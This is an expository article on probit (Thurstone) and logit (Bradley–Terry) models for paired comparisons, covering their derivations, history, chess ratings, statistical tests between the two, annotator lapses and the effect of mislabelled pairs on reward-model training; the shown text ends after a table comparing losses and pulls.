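# Normal or Gumbel errors in learning from paired comparisons: Thurstone (probit) and Bradley–Terry (logit) models

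## How paired comparisons become scores under the two models

A paired comparison is a judgement about which of two options is better, such as the neater of two handwriting samples, the stronger of two chess players, or the more helpful of two chatbot answers. People find these judgements easy to make, but they disagree with one another and, when asked again, with their own earlier answers. Statisticians turn many inconsistent judgements into a usable measure by fitting a model that gives each option a numerical score, so that options with higher scores tend to win.

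Thurstone's 1927 model treats errors in judgement as normally distributed, which leads to the probit curve. The Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, leads to the logistic curve. Language model developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers people prefer. In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns scores from human comparisons and then grades new answers. These scores are called rewards.

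### Two error distributions, two links

Take two answers, A and B, with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$. If judges followed the scores without error, the answer with the higher score would win every time. A random utility model makes room for inconsistency. On each occasion the judge perceives the value of A as $s_A + e_A$ and the value of B as $s_B + e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are random errors, and picks the answer with the higher perceived value. A wins when

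$$e_B - e_A < s_A - s_B.$$

The probability that A wins therefore depends only on the score difference, $d = s_A - s_B$, and the distribution of the difference between the errors. The curve that turns $d$ into a probability is called the link. An upset, a win for the option with the lower score, happens when the error difference favors that option and is larger than the score difference.

Suppose that both errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, and the variances add, so $e_B - e_A$ has mean zero and variance $2\tau^2$. It falls below $d$ with probability $\Phi(d/(\tau\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting $\tau = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which is only a choice of unit, gives the probit model:

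$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi(s_A - s_B).$$

This is the simplest of the five cases in Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). The more general cases allow the errors to have unequal variances or to be correlated.

Now give each error a Gumbel distribution instead. Its distribution function is $F(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$ and its density is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, a lopsided bell with the longer tail on the right. Hold the error of A at some value $x$. A then wins if the error of B lies below $x + d$, which has probability $F(x+d) = \exp(-e^{-d}e^{-x})$. Weighting this by the density of $x$ and integrating over all $x$ gives

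$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-(1+e^{-d})\,e^{-x}\right)dx.$$

The substitution $t = e^{-x}$ turns the right-hand side into $\int_0^\infty e^{-(1+e^{-d})t}\,dt$, and that integral is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. So

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}.$$

The middle expression is the logistic function of the score difference, often written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. The last is the Bradley–Terry formula, which many authors write as $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$, with strengths $\pi_A = e^{s_A}$. This is the logit model. Gumbel errors are skewed, but the skew cancels in the subtraction, so their difference follows the symmetric logistic distribution. Nadarajah and Kotz start from this well-known fact in *A Generalized Logistic Distribution*.

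*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula. One of them, which Thompson and Singh published in 1967, explains why errors might be Gumbel. It assumes that a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the sensation is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If only the strongest stimulus registers, the sensation follows one of three extreme-value distributions, most often the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. It is hard to say which case better describes an annotator reading two long answers, so the argument is probably best taken as a reason to consider both error distributions reasonable.

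Pairwise data cannot confirm the Gumbel assumption, because the logit model for pairs specifies only the distribution of the difference between two errors, not the distribution of each error. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other error distributions, none of them appealing, also have logistic differences and so predict exactly the same results for pairs. The Gumbel becomes the only candidate once judges also choose among three options.

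### The zero point, the unit and the matched scale

Comparisons do not completely determine the scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too. Every judge also still picks the same option if all the scores and errors are multiplied by the same positive number. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for choice-modelling software, calls these changes location shift and scale shift. An analyst rules out the first by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero, and the second by fixing the spread of the errors, as in the derivations above.

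Because both models fix the spread of the errors, their scores are in units of the judges' inconsistency. If a second group of judges holds the same opinions on average but makes errors twice as large, its fitted scores are half as far apart.

The same comparisons give different score gaps depending on the unit. If annotators prefer A to B in 75 comparisons out of 100, the probit model places the two scores $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.674$ apart, and the logit model places them $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099$ apart. The probit formula above uses the standard deviation of the error difference as its unit. Thurstone used the standard deviation of a single error, so his equation has an extra factor of 1.4142 and gives a gap of 0.954. In the logistic version of the Elo chess rating, 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, so the gap is 191 points.

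A fair comparison of the two links requires a common unit. The matched scale sets one probit unit equal to 1.702 logit units, so $\Phi(d)$ is compared with $\sigma(1.702\,d)$. The two curves then stay within 0.01 of each other for every value of $d$. At $d = 1$, the probit curve gives 0.841 and the logistic curve 0.846. Giving the two error differences the same standard deviation would instead make the factor $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.814, and the gap between the curves would grow to about 0.023.

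Results for a single pair cannot distinguish the models, because both can reproduce a 75 percent win rate exactly, but adding a third option can in principle. Suppose A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C equally often. In the logit model, the odds of three to one multiply to nine to one, so A should beat C 90.0 percent of the time. In the probit model, the score differences add to 1.349, so A should beat C 91.1 percent of the time. Telling 90.0 from 91.1 percent takes many comparisons. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce printed a table of such predictions in 1959, and Yellott describes the two models' predictions as virtually identical. Hamilton and colleagues also report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

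### From handwriting samples to reward models

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of children's drawings or the strength of an opinion on a public issue. He called the psychological scale an artificial construct and defined it as the spacing of specimens that makes one observer's repeated impressions of any specimen normally distributed, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. Experiments can still test the definition, because the spacing that works for one specimen must also work for its neighbours. He proposed comparing the normal curve with triangular and other shapes to check whether it left the smallest residuals.

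When many judges each see a specimen once, as is usual in preference data for language models, normality becomes an assumption. Thurstone thought it was safe provided that the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features, and the same condition applies to preference data.

The logistic formula appeared at almost the same time, for a different purpose. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician better known for set theory, wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. His paper, dated 1928 by some authors and 1929 by others, gives each player a positive strength $u$ and sets the probability that player $r$ beats player $s$ at $u_r/(u_r+u_s)$. As Glickman points out in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted this formula, and taking logarithms of the strengths turns it into the logistic curve. Zermelo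 estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924.

Almost nobody took up Zermelo's formula for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, apparently without knowing of his paper. They advised readers to compare treatments by the logarithms of their strengths, because these lie on a linear scale. The short note *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints the passage. Frederick Mosteller had revived the normal version in 1951, so the probit model is also called the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

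Thurstone's model was a theory of noisy perception and Bradley–Terry was a formula for odds, and for some years the two looked unrelated. In 1959 Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula from his Choice Axiom, which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. Adams and Messick had already shown in 1957 that a Thurstone model with independent errors agrees with the axiom on pairs exactly when the differences between errors are logistic. Luce asked which errors would have such differences, and Holman and Marley answered that Gumbel errors do. Yellott, who recounts this history, remarks that Thurstone could hardly have thought of the Gumbel distribution in 1927, since it became prominent in statistics only the following year.

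Yellott also found a weaker requirement that implies the same conclusion. If a person is offered coffee, tea or milk, and then two identical cups of each, the probability that they take coffee should presumably not change. Among random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this for every such duplication.

The logit form reached language models through reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that early breakthrough experiments applied learning from human preferences to deep reinforcement learning, summarization and instruction following, and that today's standard reward model derives from Bradley–Terry. He justifies the formula on practical grounds, as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well. This claim is weaker than Luce's or Yellott's, and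 it would support the probit model equally if the two models fit equally well.

### What a leaderboard fits and what a reward model fits

Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, call the answer that the annotator preferred $y_c$ and the other one $y_r$, and let $r_\theta$ be the reward that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The margin is the score of the answer labelled better minus the score of the other:

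$$m = r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r).$$

A negative margin means that the model's scores contradict the label. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Under the two links this loss is

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad L_{\text{probit}} = -\log \Phi(m).$$

Both losses equal $\log 2$, about 0.693, when the margin is zero, and both shrink towards zero as the margin grows. Switching from one to the other in code changes a single function. The fair comparison on the matched scale is between $-\log\Phi(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(1.702\,m)$.

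The same losses also serve for leaderboards, such as a table of chess players or a public ranking of chatbots, but the data there look quite different. A leaderboard has few options and many comparisons of each, and every score is a free parameter. If option $i$ has beaten option $j$ on $w_{ij}$ occasions, the analyst minimises

$$-\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\log G(s_i - s_j),$$

with $G$ standing for either link. This is close to the setting that Thurstone had in mind, in which an observer compares each pair often enough to establish a proportion.

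Under the logit link, the best-fitting scores make each option's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equal to the number it actually won. Hamilton and colleagues show that requiring this equality yields the Bradley–Terry model. The fit uses only the schedule of comparisons and each option's win total. The probit link weights the comparisons unequally, so two options with the same schedule and the same number of wins can receive different scores if they beat different opponents.

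However, free scores require well-connected data. For any division of the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. An undefeated option violates this condition, and its score increases without limit because each increase makes the observed wins slightly more probable.

Preference data for reward models fall far short of this condition. A dataset may hold many thousands of answers, and an annotator usually compares each answer once, or a few times when ranking several answers to one prompt. If every answer had its own free score, fitting the model would push each winner's score infinitely far above its loser's, and no comparison would link one pair to the next. Thurstone's method would also give infinite differences, because a single verdict gives a proportion of 0 or 1, where the inverse of $\Phi$ is infinite.

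A reward model avoids the problem by computing scores from features. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a small linear layer converts its final internal state into a single number, the score. Training on one comparison changes weights that the model uses to score every answer, so it also changes the scores of other answers with similar features.

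The error model is harder to check when annotators see each pair only once, because a single label doesn't give a win rate. One can only pool many pairs to which the model gives similar margins and measure how often the labels agree with it. The scores also have a separate arbitrary zero point for each prompt, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt and any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the margin.

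The training data may also not fully determine the scale of the scores. If the network is flexible enough to order every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores lowers the loss further under either link, so there is no finite best fit. Lambert reports that developers most commonly make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. The point at which that pass ends probably influences how large the rewards are.

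Hamilton recalls that a stranger at a sports statistics conference once asked him why he would choose Bradley–Terry over Thurstone, and he could give only a vague answer about analytic niceness and simplicity. For someone training a reward model, the answer depends on whether the two curves differ where the comparisons fall, and on how wrong labels and errors that are not independent affect each fit. It also depends on whether any difference in the fit changes the order of the answers, the size of the rewards or the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

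## Where the two curves differ, and whether data can tell them apart

On the matched scale, the probit and logistic curves are never more than 0.01 apart. Few people would care whether the favourite wins 70 or 71 percent of the time. But the relative difference in the predicted chance of an upset is largest when the favourite almost always wins. There, a gap of less than one percentage point can make the chance under one model several times the chance under the other.

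### How quickly upsets become rare

Under the logit model, the chance of an upset at a score difference of $d$ is $1/(1+e^{d})$. When $d$ is large, this is close to $e^{-d}$, so each further unit of $d$ divides the chance by about 2.7.

Under the probit model, the chance of an upset is the area under the standard normal density $\varphi$ to the right of $d$. This area has no simple formula, but a short argument gives its approximate size. Every point $t$ in that region satisfies $t/d > 1$, so multiplying the density by $t/d$ can only make the area larger:

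$$1-\Phi(d)=\int_d^\infty \varphi(t)\,dt \;<\; \int_d^\infty \frac{t}{d}\,\varphi(t)\,dt \;=\; \frac{\varphi(d)}{d} \;=\; \frac{e^{-d^2/2}}{d\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The bound becomes more accurate as $d$ grows. At $d=3$ it gives 0.148 percent, and the exact value is 0.135 percent. So, up to a constant factor, the upset chance falls like $e^{-d^2/2}/d$. Because the exponent contains $d^2$, each additional unit of $d$ cuts the chance by a larger factor than the last.

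The table compares the two models on the matched scale, where the logit chance is $1/(1+e^{1.702\,d})$.

| Score difference (probit units) | Upset chance, probit | Upset chance, logit | One upset in (probit) | One upset in (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 44 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 741 | 166 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | about 31,600 | 906 |

At a gap in strength of one unit, upsets are slightly more common under the probit model. The curves cross at about 1.2 units, where the favourite wins 89 percent of the time, and beyond that point upsets are more common under the logit model. They are 4.5 times as common as under the probit model at three units and about 35 times as common at four.

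### A chain of three options

Counting upsets between two options cannot test the table's predictions for a pair three units apart, because nobody can observe a score difference directly and either model can match any win rate for a single pair. As in the earlier 75 percent example, a test needs a third option, so that the results for the two closer pairs imply a prediction for the most distant one.

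Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time. In the logit model the odds multiply, so A's odds of beating C are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and A should win 98.8 percent of the time. In the probit model the distances add. A and B are $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.282$ units apart, as are B and C, so A and C are 2.563 units apart and A should win 99.5 percent of the time. C's chance of winning is therefore 1.22 percent under the logit model and 0.52 percent under the probit model.

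How many comparisons of A with C would it take to tell which prediction is right? Assume that the logit model is true and that the analyst knows the two 90 percent figures exactly. Each upset is then 2.35 times as probable under the logit model, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that model by 2.35. Each win for A multiplies them by 0.993. On average, one comparison adds

$$0.0122\,\ln\frac{0.0122}{0.0052}+0.9878\,\ln\frac{0.9878}{0.9948}\approx 0.00344$$

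to the logarithm of the odds. An analyst who starts with even odds and wants to reach 20 to 1 needs a total of $\ln 20 = 2.996$, which takes about 870 comparisons. If the probit model is the true one, reaching 20 to 1 in its favour takes about 1,150.

Even with 870 comparisons, chance can favour the wrong model. The data would contain about 10.6 upsets on average if the logit model is true and 4.5 if the probit model is. If the logit model is true, there is still roughly a one in six chance of seven upsets or fewer, which would favour the probit model.

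The models differ more in the tails, where pairs are more lopsided, but such pairs also produce fewer upsets to count. The next table repeats the calculation for other chains, again assuming the logit model is true and the analyst knows the win rates of the closer pairs exactly.

| A beats B, and B beats C | C beats A, logit | C beats A, probit | Comparisons of A with C for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
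| 75% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 3,900 |
| 85% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1,070 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.52% | 870 |
| 95% | 0.28% | 0.050% | 1,220 |
| 99% | 0.010% | 0.0002% | 9,300 |

So the 90 percent chain is close to the best case for this design. It also assumes that the win rates are known exactly, which makes the models easier to tell apart. The two predictions for A against C differ by 0.86 in log odds. If each 90 percent figure comes from 100 comparisons, sampling error alone gives the logit prediction a standard error of 0.47, more than half that difference.

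### Attempts to separate the models statistically

Chambers and Cox studied the general problem in a 1967 *Biometrika* paper on discriminating between alternative models for binary outcomes. Neither the logit nor the probit model contains the other as a special case, so the usual test of a small model against a larger one does not apply. According to Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, they first treated the logistic model as the hypothesis under test and looked for the test with the most power to reject it if the probit model was true. Then they swapped the roles. Together, the two tests can reject either model, both or neither.

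Giles finds the simulation results for this approach discouraging because the tests need relatively large samples to have appreciable power, and he considers the available tools only modestly effective. This agrees with the chain calculation. Paired comparisons are probably a harder case than the experiments for which statisticians first developed binary models. In a drug experiment, the experimenter chooses the doses and can place some far out in the tails. In paired comparisons, the analyst has to estimate the score differences from the same answers used to test the curve, so the fitted scores can shift in a way that hides part of the misfit.

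The two models can be nearly indistinguishable in a very small dataset. Aslam, Gilani and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of the TM–Model via Bayesian Approach*, simulated 30 comparisons for each pair among three treatments and fitted the probit model. The most lopsided pair split 23 to 7. A standard goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.35, which is no evidence against the model. Fitting the logit model to the same 90 results gives a p-value of about 0.34, and the two models' expected win counts differ by less than a tenth of a win for every pair.

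Larger datasets often give the same impression. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) fits both models to a well-known set of crab measurements to predict each animal's sex. These are not paired comparisons, but the links are the same. For the four body measurements the paper lists, the probit coefficient is between 0.573 and 0.576 times the logit coefficient. The paper concludes that the two models are structurally equivalent, and that probit regression will work wherever logistic regression has. The near-constant ratio supports using either model to find out which measurements matter and in what proportion. But it is weak evidence about the tails, because most of the information about a coefficient comes from cases where the outcome is uncertain.

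Stern took a different approach and built a family of models with the two rivals at its ends. The construction in Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, starts from a contest in which players score points. Let A and B score at random moments, at average rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, and let the first to reach $r$ points win. The time a player needs for $r$ points follows a gamma distribution with shape $r$, so A wins if one gamma variable is smaller than another. When $r$ is a whole number there is an equivalent description. Each new point goes to A with probability $p=\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, and A wins by taking at least $r$ of the first $2r-1$ points:

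$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_{k=r}^{2r-1}\binom{2r-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{2r-1-k}.$$

If the first point decides the result, $r=1$ and the sum reduces to $p$, the Bradley–Terry formula with the scoring rates as strengths. As $r$ increases, the result depends on the sum of many small random events, whose distribution approaches the normal, and the family approaches the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Thompson and Singh draw a similar contrast between a single dominant stimulus and an average over many. An annotator who rejects an answer because of one glaring error may be closer to $r=1$, and one who weighs tone, accuracy and length may be closer to a large $r$.

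Members of the family also make similar predictions. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, A should beat C 98.8 percent of the time for $r=1$, 99.1 percent for $r=2$, 99.2 percent for $r=3$ and 99.5 percent in the limit. An analyst who treats $r$ as unknown has to distinguish between predictions even closer together than those of the two standard models.

Stern applied the family to data sets and in 1992 published a paper titled *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* Linear here means that the win probability depends only on a difference between scores. Later authors mostly cite the paper to support the claim that the models are equivalent. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, cite it and Chambers and Cox when they remark that the fitted models are similar. Varin (2024) likewise notes in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired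 Comparisons* that the logit and probit functions are nearly proportional except in the tails, so a difference in fit is usually hard to see.

Because the two models are nearly equivalent, people can choose between them on other grounds. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which introduces software for behavioural researchers, lists four reasons for building on Bradley–Terry: the model gives nearly the same estimates as Thurstone's, is widely used, has many extensions and is easier to compute.

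*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) disputes part of this consensus. It interprets Stern's 1992 paper as suggesting that the exact choice of model matters little in applications, but argues that two such models can differ significantly in how accurately their parameters can be estimated from data. Its results cover comparisons among any number of options, but pairs are enough to show the effect. The Fisher information, the usual measure of how much one comparison reveals about a score, is $G'(d)^2/[G(d)(1-G(d))]$, where $G$ is the link and $G'$ its slope. On the matched scale, a comparison between equal options carries similar information under the two models, 0.72 units for logit and 0.64 for probit. When the options are four probit units apart, the values are 0.0032 and 0.0006. Two analysts using different models could therefore report almost the same scores with rather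 different error bars, especially for options compared only with much better or much worse ones.

A more recent test, from *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models* (2026), examines the tails directly. When a person rejects an option that looks very attractive on an observed variable, an even larger error must have outweighed the attraction. How quickly such rejections become rare as the option becomes more attractive depends on the tail of the errors, so the analyst can study the tail without fitting a model or assuming a particular link. But the method only sorts error distributions into broad classes by their tails, and the normal and the logistic belong to the same class, so rejecting that class would count against both models. The test is probably best suited to detecting errors with much heavier tails than either.

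The logit model has one advantage for anyone who wants to check it. Glickman (1993), in *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, cites Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 result that Bradley–Terry is the only linear paired comparison model in which, for a given schedule, the options' win totals contain all the information about their scores. Once the totals are fixed, the probability of each pattern of who beat whom therefore does not depend on the scores. An analyst can simulate patterns with the same totals and check whether the real one contains too few or too many upsets between distant options. The test doesn't use estimated scores, so adjusting them to fit the data cannot mask a poor fit. It works for a leaderboard with many repeated comparisons but is of little use for preference data in which an annotator compares each answer only once.

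### Chess ratings and other contests

Chess has produced vast numbers of results, and its rating systems have used both curves. Arpad Elo's original system assumed that a player's performance varies normally from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 rating points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283. The United States Chess Federation later adopted the logistic curve.

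The two versions give almost the same expectations for ordinary pairings. With a 200-point advantage, the stronger player should win 76.0 percent of the time under either curve, leaving draws aside. With a 400-point advantage, the figures are 92.1 percent under the normal curve and 90.9 percent under the logistic. With an 800-point advantage, the weaker player should win 0.23 percent of games under the normal curve and about four times as many, 0.99 percent, under the logistic.

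The usual explanation for the change is that weaker players win more often than the normal curve predicts. Even if they do, the differences between performances may still be normal rather than logistic, because ratings are only estimates. A player may have improved since the last update or be overrated after a lucky tournament. Glickman stresses that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models both assume that abilities stay constant over the period of the data, and he warns against using them blindly when abilities change. In his model, which he applied to the 1988–89 chess World Cup, each player's strength drifts at random between tournaments, so uncertainty about it grows until new results arrive.

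Uncertainty in the ratings makes upsets more common under any link. Suppose the normal curve is exactly right and two players are rated 800 points apart. If the rating difference has a standard error of 195 points, the two variances add, and the weaker player's chance of winning rises from 0.23 percent to 0.99 percent, which is the logistic value. If chess players produce more upsets than the normal curve predicts, the cause may therefore be the curve, errors in the ratings, or both. The logistic curve may still be the better choice for a federation that wants accurate forecasts from imperfect ratings. A reward model's scores are also imperfect estimates, so developers face the same ambiguity when they compare its score margins with human labels.

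One can also estimate the curve from data instead of choosing between two fixed ones. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell (2025), in *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*, did this for 11 real data sets. They gave each competitor a skill between 0 and 1, interpreted as a percentile, and modeled the chance that one competitor beats another as an unknown smooth function of both skills. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the skills for a given function and improving the function for the estimated skills. They represented the function with polynomials and, separately, with a small neural network. Both versions recovered four known functions from simulated tournaments of 1,024 players with 64 matches each, and they agreed closely with each other on the real data.

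They found that dominance contests among monkeys, dogs, baboons and mice gave steep curves, almost like steps, so the stronger animal nearly always won. Hiring between university departments looked similar. Basketball, soccer, tennis and chess gave flatter curves, with more upsets. They also report that the chance of winning depends on where the two competitors stand as well as how far apart they are, and conclude that the data do not support the standard assumption that only the difference matters.

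This conclusion would count against both models, but it depends on the percentile scale. Suppose the logit model is exactly right and strengths are normally distributed. The step from the 50th to the 60th percentile then covers 0.25 standard deviations of strength, and the step from the 89th to the 99th covers 1.10, so two competitors ten percentiles apart would be far less evenly matched at the top than in the middle. An analyst who looked only at percentile differences would see a dependence on position, even though the win probability depended only on the difference in strength. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell themselves note that changing the distribution of skills is equivalent to changing the function. Rejecting the difference assumption would require showing that no rescaling of the skills makes it hold.

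Their forecasts for men's tennis are stronger evidence that the usual curve can be improved. They estimated the function from matches in 2021 and 2022, predicted each day's matches in 2023 and 2024 from the preceding 12 months of results, and simulated bets at a bookmaker's odds. Betting on Bradley–Terry predictions did slightly better than betting at random, while betting on the estimated function's predictions made a profit even after the bookmaker's margin. The test covers only one sport over two years, and the flexible function could fit the spacing of the players as well as the shape of the curve, so the link may account for only part of the improvement. They did not test the probit model, which they describe as essentially equivalent to Bradley–Terry.

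The estimated function can produce more than one peak in the distribution of a player's likely skill. The logit and probit models cannot, because the shape of their likelihoods allows only one peak. This difference is relevant to judges as well as athletes. Flavio Cobolli, a young Italian player, had an erratic 2024 season with several surprising wins and several surprising losses. He might have been a strong player who was sometimes unlucky or a weaker one who was sometimes lucky. The estimated function gave multiple peaks corresponding to such different explanations, while the logit and probit models both estimate a skill somewhere in between.

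### When a judge stops paying attention

Evidence from human judgements is scarcer, and some of the most detailed comes from a study of online advertising auctions. In *PreferenceNet*, Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021) needed a realistic model of human error so that they could train auction systems on human ideas of fairness. They recruited 140 participants in the United States through an online survey platform. They told each participant that an advertising auction is fair if two demographic groups see each advertisement at equal rates, then asked them to judge 30 scenarios, drawn from a pool of 64, as fair or unfair. Every scenario had a numerical score based on that definition, so the researchers could see how errors depended on the distance from the boundary between fair and unfair, which participants placed at about 0.7.

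Errors were most common near the boundary, as a random utility model would predict, and the probit curve followed the data closely there. Further out, the error rate levelled off while the curve kept falling, so Peri and colleagues added a minimum error rate of 15 percent to their model. (Their printed formula takes the smaller of two quantities, which would make 15 percent a maximum, but the text clearly describes a minimum.) With this minimum and a second adjustable constant, the quantiles of the simulated errors matched those of the survey with an $R^2$ of 0.972. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose both constants to make the same two distributions agree.

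This is not good evidence for the logit model. At three probit units from the boundary, the probit model predicts an error rate of 0.13 percent and the logit model 0.60 percent. Both predictions are far too low if the observed rate is 15 percent. The survey also asked about one scenario at a time. Peri and colleagues ran a second survey, in which 345 people chose the fairer of two scenarios, but used those answers to train the auction system, not to test the error curve.

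Some answers may have had little to do with the scenarios. This would explain the floor more simply than Peri and colleagues' view that human understanding of fairness is inherently noisy. The median participant finished the survey in six minutes, which leaves at most 12 seconds per question, including the time spent learning the definition. People answering that quickly may skim, press the wrong button or guess. Psychologists call such failures lapses. Unlike the errors in a random utility model, lapses are equally likely however far apart the options are.

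The logit and probit models both assume that a large enough score difference makes an error as rare as one likes, so neither can represent lapses. A small addition fixes this. Sánchez Catalina and Cantwell quote a formula that Jerdee and Newman used in 2024 for games and social hierarchies. For a score difference $d$, it can be written as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\beta d),$$

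where $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve. One can read it as a judge who flips a coin with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the logit model. The upset chance then never falls below $\alpha/2$. Replacing $\sigma(\beta d)$ with $\Phi(d)$ gives a probit model with lapses. If coin flips were the whole explanation for the 15 percent floor in the fairness survey, participants would have been guessing on 30 percent of the questions.

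Far lower lapse rates are enough to spoil a test between the two links. A judge whose errors are exactly normal but who flips a coin on 2 percent of comparisons would produce upsets 3.2 percent of the time at a difference of two probit units, the same rate as in the logit model. An analyst who compared only the two standard curves would probably decide that the errors were logistic. At three units the judge's upset rate is 1.1 percent, well above the logit prediction, and at four units it is 1.0 percent, about nine times the logit prediction. To match the logit model at three units, the judge needs to flip a coin on only about one in 107 comparisons.

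Better data can separate the two explanations. Under the logit model, the upset rate keeps falling by a factor of about 5.5 for each probit unit of difference between the options, while with lapses it levels off. Detecting this requires many comparisons between options that are very far apart, and ordinary preference data may contain few of them. If the differences between paired answers in a dataset are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one probit unit, and errors are normal too, labels agree with the true ordering 75 percent of the time, and about 270 pairs in every 100,000 are more than three units apart. Among those 270 pairs, the probit model predicts fewer than one upset and the logit model one or two. A lapse rate of 2 percent would add nearly three more.

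A dataset of that size could still separate the two curves if the true scores were known, because small differences in the middle of the range also add up over 100,000 comparisons. In practice the scores come from a reward model, and its errors flatten the relation between margins and win rates, much as outdated ratings do in chess. Recent work on how to collect human judgements often assumes a link without testing it. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025), for example, presents both models but uses only Bradley–Terry to study how random judgement errors and unequal expertise affect different methods of choosing pairs.

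To find out which curve suits a group of annotators, a developer could mix some easy pairs in with the ordinary ones and show them to many people. The error rate on the easiest pairs would estimate the lapse rate. Once both models include that rate, chains of pairs with win rates of around 90 percent would offer the best chance of telling the curves apart. Without an estimate of the lapse rate, a better fit for the logit model may only mean that its heavier tail assigns more probability to careless answers. A language model acting as the judge could compare thousands of pairs cheaply, although its errors need not resemble those of people.

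## What a wrong label does to each fit

If an annotator presses the wrong button on an easy comparison, the label records a win for an option that scores far below the other. The probit model gives this result a much lower probability than the logit model does. Maximum likelihood moves the scores towards values that make the observed labels more probable, so the mistake distorts a probit fit more than a logit fit. How much more depends on how far apart the two options are and on which other comparisons involve them.

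### The loss and the pull of one label

For either link $G$, the loss on a label with margin $m$ is $-\log G(m)$, and its derivative is $-G'(m)/G(m)$. The size of this derivative measures how hard the label pushes the two scores in the direction it indicates, and the rest of this section calls it the label's pull. On the matched scale,

$$\text{probit pull}=\frac{\varphi(m)}{\Phi(m)},\qquad \text{logit pull}=1.702\,\sigma(-1.702\,m).$$

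The logit pull cannot exceed 1.702, because $\sigma$ never exceeds 1. The logit loss is therefore almost a straight line at large negative margins.

The probit pull has no such ceiling. Write $m=-d$ for a label that contradicts a score difference of $d$. The upset chance $\Phi(-d)$ is smaller than $\varphi(d)/d$, by the tail bound used earlier, so dividing $\varphi(d)$ by it gives more than $d$. A similar bound from the other side completes the picture:

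$$d<\frac{\varphi(d)}{\Phi(-d)}<d+\frac1d.$$

In the probit fit, the pull of a wrong label grows roughly in proportion to the margin $d$, and the loss grows roughly as $d^2/2$. A closer approximation to the loss is $d^2/2+\ln d+0.919$, which gives 10.31 at $d=4$; the exact value is 10.36.

| Margin (probit units) | Loss, probit | Loss, logit | Pull, probit | Pull, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.44 |
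| −2 | 3.78 | 3.44 | 2.37 | 1.65 |
| −3 | 6.61 | 5.11 | 3.28 | 1.69 |
| −4 | 10.36 | 6.81 | 4.23 | 1.70 |

The probit and logit pulls differ by about 6 percent at a margin of −1, but at −4 the probit pull is two and a half times the logit pull.

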